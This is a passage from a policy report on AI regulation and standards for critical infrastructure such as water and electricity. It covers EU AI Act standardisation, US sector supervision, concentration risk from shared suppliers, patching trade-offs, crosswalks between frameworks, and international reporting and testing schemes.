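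The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint, since the delay leaves the content of most duties unchanged.

### Electricity and finance in North America

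The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so duties depend on the sector. Electricity and finance were strictly supervised long before AI, but they treat suppliers differently.

| | Bulk electricity | US banking |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), subject to government approval | Banking supervisors, with voluntary guidance from the Treasury |
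| Who holds the duty | Registered owners, operators and users of the grid | The bank |
| Legal force | Mandatory standards, with US fines that can exceed $1 million a day per violation | Binding law on safe banking, with guidance on how to manage models |
| Reach over suppliers | Indirect, through the operator's purchasing | Supervisors can examine some service providers directly |

NERC's standards assign each task to a type of organisation, such as the transmission operator for an area. Certified staff must run its control room. If an AI tool recommends the wrong switching, the operator is still responsible for the result. The supply chain standard, CIP-013, requires grid companies to plan for risks from vendors when they buy equipment and software, but it places no obligations on the vendors. It also covers only the high-voltage grid and large power stations, so a local distribution company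 may fall outside it.

This arrangement makes it easy to identify who is responsible, which is useful after a blackout. Its weakness is that a grid company may have to answer for a model it cannot inspect. The company can refuse to buy the model, but that gives it little leverage if only three companies sell a good one.

The federal government has also taken a more direct role in the grid. In August 2026, Trump declared the security of the bulk-power system a national emergency (Regan, *Powering the Future*, 2026).

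A bank that uses a vendor's model remains responsible for it, and supervisors have long expected banks to have each model challenged by people who did not build it. In February 2026, the Treasury released a voluntary version of NIST's AI risk management framework for financial firms. It has 230 control objectives, and the ones that apply to a firm depend on how far it has adopted AI.

Banking supervisors can also examine some of the companies that provide services to banks, under a 1962 law. A similar power would probably help an operator that rents its AI from a much larger company more than another list of controls would. One examiner could inspect a supplier on behalf of hundreds of customers that could not get access on their own. Water utilities in the United States are not covered by NERC's mandatory standards or by a comparable power to examine suppliers.

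### When many operators depend on one supplier

A shared supplier can cause many operators to fail at once. Suppose 50 utilities each run their own forecasting model, and each model is unavailable on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Five or more would be down on the same day less than once in a million years. If all 50 rent the same model from the same cloud provider, and that service fails on one day in 1,000, they all lose their forecasts on the same day about once every three years. On average, each utility loses its forecasts equally often in both cases, so its own risk assessment would not show the difference.

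The 50 utilities may still be right to share a provider. A large cloud company can afford security staff that a town's water company cannot, and its service might fail five times less often. Each utility would benefit, but all 50 would still fail together about once every 14 years. Only someone who looks at the whole sector can weigh the benefit to each utility against the risk of a simultaneous failure, so governments have a strong reason to collect data on who depends on whom. Buying from two suppliers helps only if they do not both rent the same model or the same servers.

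Pendleton and colleagues made a similar argument about cloud companies in 2024, and their December 2026 paper extends it to AI, where a handful of companies receive most of the investment. They also point out that infrastructure increasingly depends on AI, which itself depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. Another think tank report, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), warns that disruption in a data centre could cause cascading failures in other critical systems.

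Suppose a water utility supplies cooling water to the data centre that runs its forecasts. A bad forecast lowers the pressure, the data centre overheats and shuts down, and the utility then has no forecast to help it restore the pressure. Each organisation's risk assessment lists the other as a reliable supplier, which could be accurate on every ordinary day but misses this failure. The utility can restore the pressure without the forecast if it keeps its old pumping timetable on a computer in the plant and practises using it, as long as the pumps and their power supply do not also depend on the data centre.

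### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, called on the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that without a designation the sector lacks formal coordination with government, channels for sharing information, a map of its important assets and suitable protection standards. ARI counts frontier models, data centres and specialised hardware as part of the sector and wants CISA to lead on its cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

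ARI's most convincing argument is the one about mapping assets. Nobody can estimate the damage from a failed data centre without knowing which hospitals and grid operators use it. But the government could draw such a map without creating a new sector, and much of what ARI describes already belongs to the information technology, communications and energy sectors. HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* argues that the well-known model developers are only part of what should count as AI critical infrastructure. A wide definition would include the important suppliers but might also include thousands of companies whose failure would inconvenience only their customers.

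Choosing a lead agency would be difficult too, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not by itself create security duties. Water is a designated sector, yet many American water utilities remain poorly protected.

The EU decides what is critical based on the service rather than the technology. Its list of essential services already includes cloud computing and data centres, so a member state can identify a particular provider as critical because of what depends on it. The United States could reasonably do the same for the few AI services whose failure would stop other sectors from working.

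### The outages of November 2026 and the rush to patch

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Officials connected only the NSA's outage to AI, and the connection was indirect. The director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found.

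This single case shows that patching can cause outages, but not that hasty patching is a widespread cause of them. Operators now have more patches to install and good reason to install them quickly. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report published the same week, warns that attackers are using AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up.

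Whether to patch immediately depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing a £200,000 outage at a utility, and two weeks of testing cuts the chance to 0.5%. A successful attack would cost £2 million.

| | Expected loss if the utility patches now | Expected loss if it tests for two weeks first |
|---|---|---|
| Login page on the internet, 0.2% chance of attack per day | £10,000 | About £57,000 |
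| Isolated pump controller, 0.01% chance of attack per day | £10,000 | About £3,800 |

The utility should patch the login page today but test the controller's patch before installing it, so a single deadline for every system would not suit both.

The risk of an outage also grows with the number of patches. If the utility installed 40 untested patches in a month, each with a 5% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage would be 87%. Testing them all would reduce this to 18%, but the utility may have only two engineers who can do the work.

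Every organisation in this chain can act responsibly and the operator can still receive more patches than it has time to test. The AI developer reports the flaws its model finds, the vendor releases patches quickly, and the government urges operators to install them. The operator can rank its systems by exposure and keep a way to undo each patch, but the number of patches it receives depends on developers and vendors. They could report the most dangerous flaws first, release fixes for less urgent ones in tested batches and say which patches can safely wait.

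## How technical standards for AI are written and gain legal force

Two committees write most of the AI standards that a water utility or its supplier is likely to come across. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) writes international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The documents look much alike, but a European standard can change what a regulator has to prove about a product, which an international standard cannot do on its own.

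### From proposal to international standard

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom. Each participating country has one vote. Companies, universities and charities have no vote, but they supply the experts who draft the text and advise their national body on how to vote. A company with offices in ten countries can therefore try to influence more votes than a patients' group based in one.

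A project normally passes through six stages. The examples show where SC 42's projects stood in November 2025. They come from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start, and at least five promise to take part | Trustworthiness labels (still preparing for this vote) |
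| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Quality of the data that generative AI produces |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the committee looks for consensus | AI that nudges people towards a choice |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on a complete draft, usually for 12 weeks | Logging by AI systems |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the finished text | Human oversight of AI |
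| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies | Requirements for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006 |

A draft passes the enquiry if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Abstentions do not count. If 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the draft has its two-thirds but fails because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten national bodies that do not participate in the committee also vote for it, the negative share falls to 22.5% and the draft passes. ISO can skip the final vote if the draft passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes.

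Before the enquiry, the committee is supposed to reach consensus. ISO and IEC define this as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A single expert therefore cannot block a clause, but a whole industry or several countries probably can. The committee's leaders judge whether opposition is "sustained" and whether the group behind it is "important", which gives them considerable influence.

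### How a European standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard goes through some of the same stages, but the process begins and ends with the European Commission:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that specifies the legal requirements to cover and a deadline.
2. Experts in JTC 21, who join through their national bodies, write a draft.
3. National bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and vote on the draft.
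4. They normally hold a second, formal vote on the finished text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets the law's requirements.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette.

JTC 21 can also adopt an international standard or develop one jointly with SC 42, as it is doing for logging. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Since 2022, however, EU law has allowed only national bodies from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area to make decisions on requested standards. British experts can help draft a standard for the AI Act, but BSI's vote cannot determine whether it passes.

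The European Commission follows the drafting of the standards closely but does not write them. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. It also said that a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together.

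For the final assessment, officials use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that others can reproduce, and requirements for the product rather than the company. The draft on risk management might not meet the wording requirement, because it lets each provider set its own limit on acceptable risk. The focus on products suits standards for physical goods, such as pressure valves, better than a quality management standard, which is almost entirely about the company.

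### What the presumption of conformity covers

Once the Commission has cited a standard, the law presumes that a provider following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Without a cited standard, the supplier of the utility's pump controller would have to persuade an inspector that its own methods were good enough. Providers may still choose other methods, but the European Ombudsman has pointed out that following the standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance.

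The presumption is narrower than the phrase "complies with the AI Act" suggests:

- It extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, which an annex to each harmonised standard lists clause by clause. A supplier that follows the standard on logging gets no help with data quality.
- It starts with the citation. A published standard that the Commission has not cited has no such effect.
- It depends on the provider actually following the standard, and buying a copy or hiring a consultant is not enough.

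An authority can challenge a provider by showing either that the provider departed from the standard, so the presumption never arose, or that it followed the standard and still broke the law. For example, a provider's written incident-handling procedure might match every clause, while its records show that reports from small utilities sat unread for months. Article 82 also allows authorities to demand action when a high-risk system complies with the Act but endangers people.

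If the standard itself is at fault, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Southbank's residents could not file an objection themselves, so they would have to persuade their government or the Parliament to file one.

The presumption also has little bearing on private disputes. In the 2016 *James Elliott* case, over defective stone under a building in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the presumption did not determine whether the stone was good enough under ordinary Irish sales law. A household with a flooded cellar could presumably make a similar argument that the presumption does not determine whether a pump controller was good enough.

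### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act

EN 18286 specifies how providers should set up the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk AI. It was the first AI standard to complete the European standards process.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission sends its first request for AI standards |
| October 2024 | CEN and CENELEC approve the project |
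| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees unanimously on a draft |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry and national vote |
| 11 June 2026 | A formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 30 July 2026 | They announce its publication |
| 14 October 2026 | The *Official Journal* carries the citation |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces it |

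Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates and notes that 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment, as well as the national bodies. The date of the formal vote comes from an iTeh Standards catalogue entry. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, gives the dates of adoption and citation. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports the Commission's announcement.

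Smith explains that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the Act rather than how good a product is. Its clauses cover matters such as data, suppliers, changes to the AI system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applying to any sector. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers a company's procedures, not the accuracy of a particular model.

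The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 instead but rejected it. The two management systems have different purposes and define "risk" differently, since the Act is concerned with harm to people, while ISO/IEC 42001 also covers the organisation's own objectives. Another obstacle, according to Smith, is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers select from a list of controls, which a harmonised standard is not allowed to do. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its work, and an annex to EN 18286 shows which clauses correspond, but the certificate does not give the company a presumption of conformity.

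There is also some legal doubt about whether EN 18286, the quality management standard, can confer the presumption of conformity. The European Commission wrote in its amended request, following Article 40 of the Act, that the presumption covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The Commission has consistently treated Article 17 as something a harmonised standard can cover, and authorities will probably accept that. But Smith wrote only that EN 18286 would "hopefully" confer the presumption, and a provider in a serious dispute can expect the other side's lawyers to raise the point.

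### Where the other requested standards stand

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, several of which share a document. The steps below are as ETUC reported them in November 2025, except those for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

| Area | Document | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Released for comment in May 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | One standard on datasets and another on bias | Working drafts expected in December 2025 |
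| Logging | prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | First in drafting; three-month vote on the second due to open on 18 November 2025 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-1 | In drafting, with a new scope |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In drafting, with a new scope |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-2, plus standards on language and computer vision | Main document in drafting; language standard out for comment as a committee draft |
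| Robustness | prEN 18229-2 and ISO/IEC 24029-3 | First in drafting; enquiry vote on the second expected in November 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | *Cybersecurity Specification for AI Systems* | With the Commission for a preview before the enquiry |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | A framework for assessing AI systems | In development in September 2025 |

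EN 18286 appears to be the only AI standard the Commission has cited, 50 weeks after its enquiry began. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in spring 2027, and a draft that entered its enquiry today in late November 2027. The high-risk rules for infrastructure start to apply on 2 December 2027. A supplier that waited for the last standards before designing its product would have a few days to comply, so it makes more sense to work from the drafts and correct the design later.

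### Why the standards are late

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025 and later moved the deadline to August 2026. It had made its first request 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the experts began drafting requirements for a law that was still changing. The JTC 21 secretariat gave other reasons for the delay in a presentation to governments, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025): the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

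European standards take about six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 took less than two years from project approval to publication, so JTC 21 was faster than usual, but the legislators had allowed too little time. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a reform to cut the average to four years, but even a four-year process that started in May 2023 would have missed the Act's original date of August 2026.

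In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took two steps that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the national vote in the enquiry was positive. In that case, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

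Postponing the comments is more worrying than skipping the vote, since national bodies will already have voted once on the whole text. If a consumer group points out during the enquiry that an accuracy test hides errors in small districts, the draft could still pass, and CEN and CENELEC could publish it with the flaw. Suppliers who use the weak test would then get the presumption of conformity until a second edition appears. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, but it would also be under pressure to have something ready by December 2027.

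Some JTC 21 experts objected to the decision, and ETUC reported that the committee's chair had drawn up a plan to take their concerns into account. EN 18286 seems to have had its formal vote after all.

If a standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which also carry a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Common Specifications* that such specifications should remain an exception, with clearer safeguards for openness and legitimacy. This is sensible because specifications drafted in a hurry would attract the same complaints as the standards and have less technical expertise behind them.

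### Who writes the standards?

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominated the work on the standards. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, any consultants' clients, and the committees' minutes and working documents.

The Commission replied that, in a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. This result is a serious answer to the claim of domination, but outsiders cannot check it. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the list of members shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. An "independent" expert could be a retired engineer or a consultant who advises a technology company.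 Even an accurate headcount would not show which experts had time to work on the text.

Small organisations hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

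Taking part in standards work is a much greater burden for small organisations than for large ones. A charity with five employees that assigns one of them to standards for a day a week gives up 4% of its working time, while a company with 50,000 employees could assign someone full-time for 0.002%. The EU pays the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year, but this has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to construction products. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, has also paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts. That averages roughly €7,800 each, which would pay for travel to some meetings but not for two years of drafting.

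The Commission defends the central role of companies by saying that they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. Both points are true, and a standard written without engineers would be worse. But the residents who depend on a pump controller also know things the committee needs to know, such as which faults go unreported, and unlike companies, they have no customers to whom they can pass on the cost of attending meetings.

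### Access to the texts and the Malamud judgment

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and their national members sell standards to help fund the system. Selling standards is a reasonable way to fund voluntary technical guidance, but it is harder to defend when a standard helps determine what the law requires.

Carl Malamud's organisation Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In the Malamud judgment of 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four requested.

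The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after it has cited them. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026, although shops still sell it. The Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court left that question open.

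Free access to a standard after it is cited helps small suppliers comply, but it comes too late for people who want to change the text. They can ask to comment during the public enquiry. By then the draft is complete, and the minutes that would show why the experts rejected an alternative remain confidential.

### Value judgements and the Ombudsman's request

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry, European Ombudsman Anjinho observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. For example, choosing how much worse a model may perform for one district than for another is partly a political decision, even if it ends up as a number in a table, as a mostly engineering decision like the thickness of a pipe does.

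The Commission responds that elected legislators set the requirements and that it checks every standard against them before citing it. The legislators often left the requirements vague, however, which weakens this defence. If the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a standard sets a specific level, the Commission can confirm that the level is defensible but cannot determine from the Act which level is right. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements.

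Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that these rules would exclude every expert who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it doesn't justify keeping employers secret, because the committee could require experts to declare their employer and clients and still let them take part.

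CEN and CENELEC gave their own position in a reply attached to the Commission's. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work, and their code of conduct protects participants' identities and affiliations. They pointed to the public enquiry, which is open to all through national members. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Confidentiality may let experts speak more frankly, or disagree with their own employer, because nobody will quote them. But the committee could publish a list of its members' employers without revealing who said what.

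On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make sure that the organisations developing AI standards work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, but the request may still have some effect because the EU is about to debate the Commission's proposed reform of the whole standardisation system. The proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology.

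### NIST's zero drafts

In the United States, NIST is trying to give outsiders more access to the early drafting of standards, the stage where they usually have the least. In a pilot project started in 2025, NIST writes "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it later offers to standards bodies as the basis for new standards. Early topics include documentation of datasets and models, and testing of AI systems.

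| | JTC 21 | NIST's zero drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the first text | Experts who join through national bodies | NIST staff, using public comments |
| Who can read early versions | Participants | Anyone |
| Who decides on the final text | National standards bodies | The standards body that takes up the draft |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity after citation | None in itself |

A member of the public could read an outline on NIST's website and email comments without joining a national committee or paying a fee. NIST still decides which comments to use. Once it hands over the zero draft, the standards body can rewrite any part of it in private, and the final version may be available only for purchase. But the zero draft would remain public, so anyone who bought the finished standard could compare the two to see what the committee changed.

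## How countries make their frameworks and standards fit together

The company that supplies the utility's pump controller may also want to sell it in the United States and Asia, where other frameworks, standards and laws apply. Countries can make this easier in ways that range from using the same terms to accepting each other's assessments.

| Degree of alignment | What countries agree on | A real case | Position for AI |
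|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | What the terms mean | ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms | Exists, with inconsistencies |
| Crosswalk | Which requirements correspond | NIST's AI RMF matched to ISO/IEC 42001 | Common |
| Common test methods | How to run and score a test | Joint tests by government AI institutes | Trials and early guidance |
| Mutual recognition | Whose assessments to accept | Finland and Singapore, on security labels for smart devices | No agreement appears to exist |

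Governments can also publish one text together, as nine agencies did with their guide to AI in operational technology.

Shared terms can still cause confusion. INCITS's *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023*, from a US standards committee, attributes some of the common ground between the AI RMF and two ISO standards to ISO/IEC 22989. But ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a "system operator" as any organisation that deploys or maintains an AI system, while in the electricity industry the term means the company that balances the grid. A software firm that installs an AI tool for a grid company is therefore a system operator under the ETSI standard, though control room staff would call it a contractor.

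### Following human oversight through a crosswalk

A crosswalk helps an organisation reuse its work. If the pump controller's supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an American customer asks about the AI RMF, the supplier can look up which of its documents are relevant to each NIST subcategory. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists about a dozen of these tables, mostly from outside organisations. NIST checks that each table describes the AI RMF accurately, but it does not endorse the document being compared or promise that either document fully covers the other.

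NIST publishes a crosswalk between its AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft supplied using the standard's final draft. Human oversight comes up mainly in four of the framework's subcategories. The last column below adds the closest duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act. NIST's only listed entry on the Act dates from January 2023 and covers the original proposal, so readers have to make the comparison with the final Act themselves.

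| NIST AI RMF | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2: policies define who oversees the AI | Staff, competence, development processes, objectives for responsible use, records of impact assessments | The deployer assigns people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system |
| Map 2.2: documents explain the system's limits and how people can oversee its output | Technical documentation, information for users, objectives for responsible use | Overseers can understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much |
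| Map 3.5: the organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes | Development processes, technical documentation, information for users | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| Manage 2.4: the organisation can override or switch off a system that misbehaves | Intended use, development processes, technical documentation, information for users | Overseers can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state |

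The most is lost in the last row, where NIST asks for working mechanisms and people who know they are responsible for using them, while the matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 mostly cover documents and processes. A supplier could satisfy all four parts, with a manual that clearly explains the stop button, and still sell a controller whose stop button leaves a valve open.

The crosswalk's row on oversight roles also leaves out authority. Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers roles, responsibilities and authorities, but the crosswalk matches it to a different subcategory, Govern 2.1. The row on oversight roles lists control B.3.2 as "Management review inputs", which is probably a mistake, because the crosswalk elsewhere calls the same control "AI roles and responsibilities", a title that fits the row much better. A fully trained night-shift operator who needs a manager's permission to stop the pumps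 would pass a check on competence but fail the Act's test.

The Act mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much, but none of the four NIST subcategories does. The Act's oversight requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include the utility's demand forecaster. A company that followed only the Act might therefore never define how operators should oversee the forecasts.

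ISO/IEC 42001 covers human oversight more fully than its headings suggest, since its guidance on responsible use includes human reviewers with authority to override the AI. A crosswalk, which maps one framework's requirements to another's, is best used as an index for finding evidence. A utility that uses AI to control equipment should then compare that evidence with the original requirement and ask an operator to stop the controller during a test.

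Some crosswalks are too coarse even for that. INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 and NIST AI RMF*, which covers a standard on impact assessment, matches the seven subcategories of Govern 1 as a group to three clauses, so readers can't tell which clause deals with, for example, retiring an old system.

### How a UK code became a European standard

On 31 January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a voluntary code on protecting AI systems from attack. It had consulted on a draft the previous summer, and reported that 80% of respondents supported its plan for a code followed by an international standard. At least 83% supported each of the draft's 12 principles. The government then added a 13th principle on the end of a system's life, including what to do with the data when an organisation retires a model.

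DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) announced that the government would take the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* explains that a specification becomes a European standard through consultation and a ballot of national standards bodies, including Britain's BSI. The ballot ran from 8 September to 8 December, and ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on the closing day, just over ten months after the Code was published.

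National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia's version was in force before the end of 2025, and Slovenia published its own in January. The standard was based on the UK's code, which the UK planned to revise to include ETSI's changes, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

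The UK brought a finished text that many organisations had already commented on, and this saved ETSI a lot of drafting. Less also depended on the resulting standard, EN 304 223, than on those for the AI Act. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), its entry in Estonia's catalogue, lists no EU directive or regulation linked to it. A supplier that follows the standard may well have a more secure product, but going by this listing, it gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission requested a separate cybersecurity standard for that purpose.

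When one framework copies text from another, it can copy the mistakes too. ETSI's standard still refers in one place to "the voluntary Code", a phrase that doesn't fit a standard. More seriously, it defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has the same wording, and both presumably mean people who are affected without using the system themselves. ETSI recommends supporting affected entities after a cyberattack, but its definition, read literally, excludes a dialysis patient whose water stops because someone hacked the pump controller.

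The standard's provisions on human oversight are also weaker than the title of that principle, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", might suggest. Developers and deployers "should" build in the means for oversight, which in a standard is only a recommendation. The binding "shall" applies where an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, and the organisation must then design, check and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. This distinction is sensible, but a supplier can avoid the stricter rule by not listing oversight as one of its controls.

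### The Hiroshima code and its public reports

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting incidents and labelling AI-generated content. The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor who followed the code.

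The OECD created a public questionnaire to help countries' frameworks and standards fit together. It tested a draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries in 2024 and opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

| Period | Participation |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 published reports |
| By the end of May 2026 | More than 50 organisations pledge to report under version 2.0 |
| June to September 2026 | 31 reports submitted |

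Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. It also combines tick boxes with written answers, which makes reports easier to compare. The organisations that pledged include OpenAI, Microsoft and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. A utility could report as a deployer.

The newest results concern AI agents. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents and that 20 of those have specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, its data and the equipment it can reach. For a control room, this is the most important assessment, because an agent's mistakes can do more harm when it is connected to a pump than when it only writes summaries.

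These numbers come from organisations that chose to take part and described their own practices. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a participant is neither an endorsement nor a certification. A public report still gives customers and journalists something to check, so a company takes a greater risk by exaggerating there than in a private file.

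The scheme overlaps with EU law less than it first appears to. In June 2026 the French non-profit CeSIA compared its questions with the AI Act and the EU's code for general-purpose models. OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, an article by CeSIA, calls the overlap substantial, because 80% of the questions refer to matters that the EU rules cover. But only 58% of those align strongly or partly:

0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46

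Fewer than half of all the questions therefore align even partly. This figure measures how much of the questionnaire has a counterpart in EU law, but a company needs to know how much of EU law the questionnaire would help it meet.

### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator.

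The network's new name describes a narrower job. Members can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on how safe it has to be, which probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to stay in it. Members still have their own aims, and NIST (2026) announced in February that its AI centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

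The network has published three joint tests:

| When | What the members did | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | The US, UK and Singapore ran three benchmarks on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Small differences in method can change the scores |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led tests of how well models follow safety rules in English and nine other languages; there was also a cybersecurity test | Testers need fuller notes from human reviewers and more than one AI judge |
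| July 2025 | Nine members tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking ability | AI judges cannot yet replace human reviewers |

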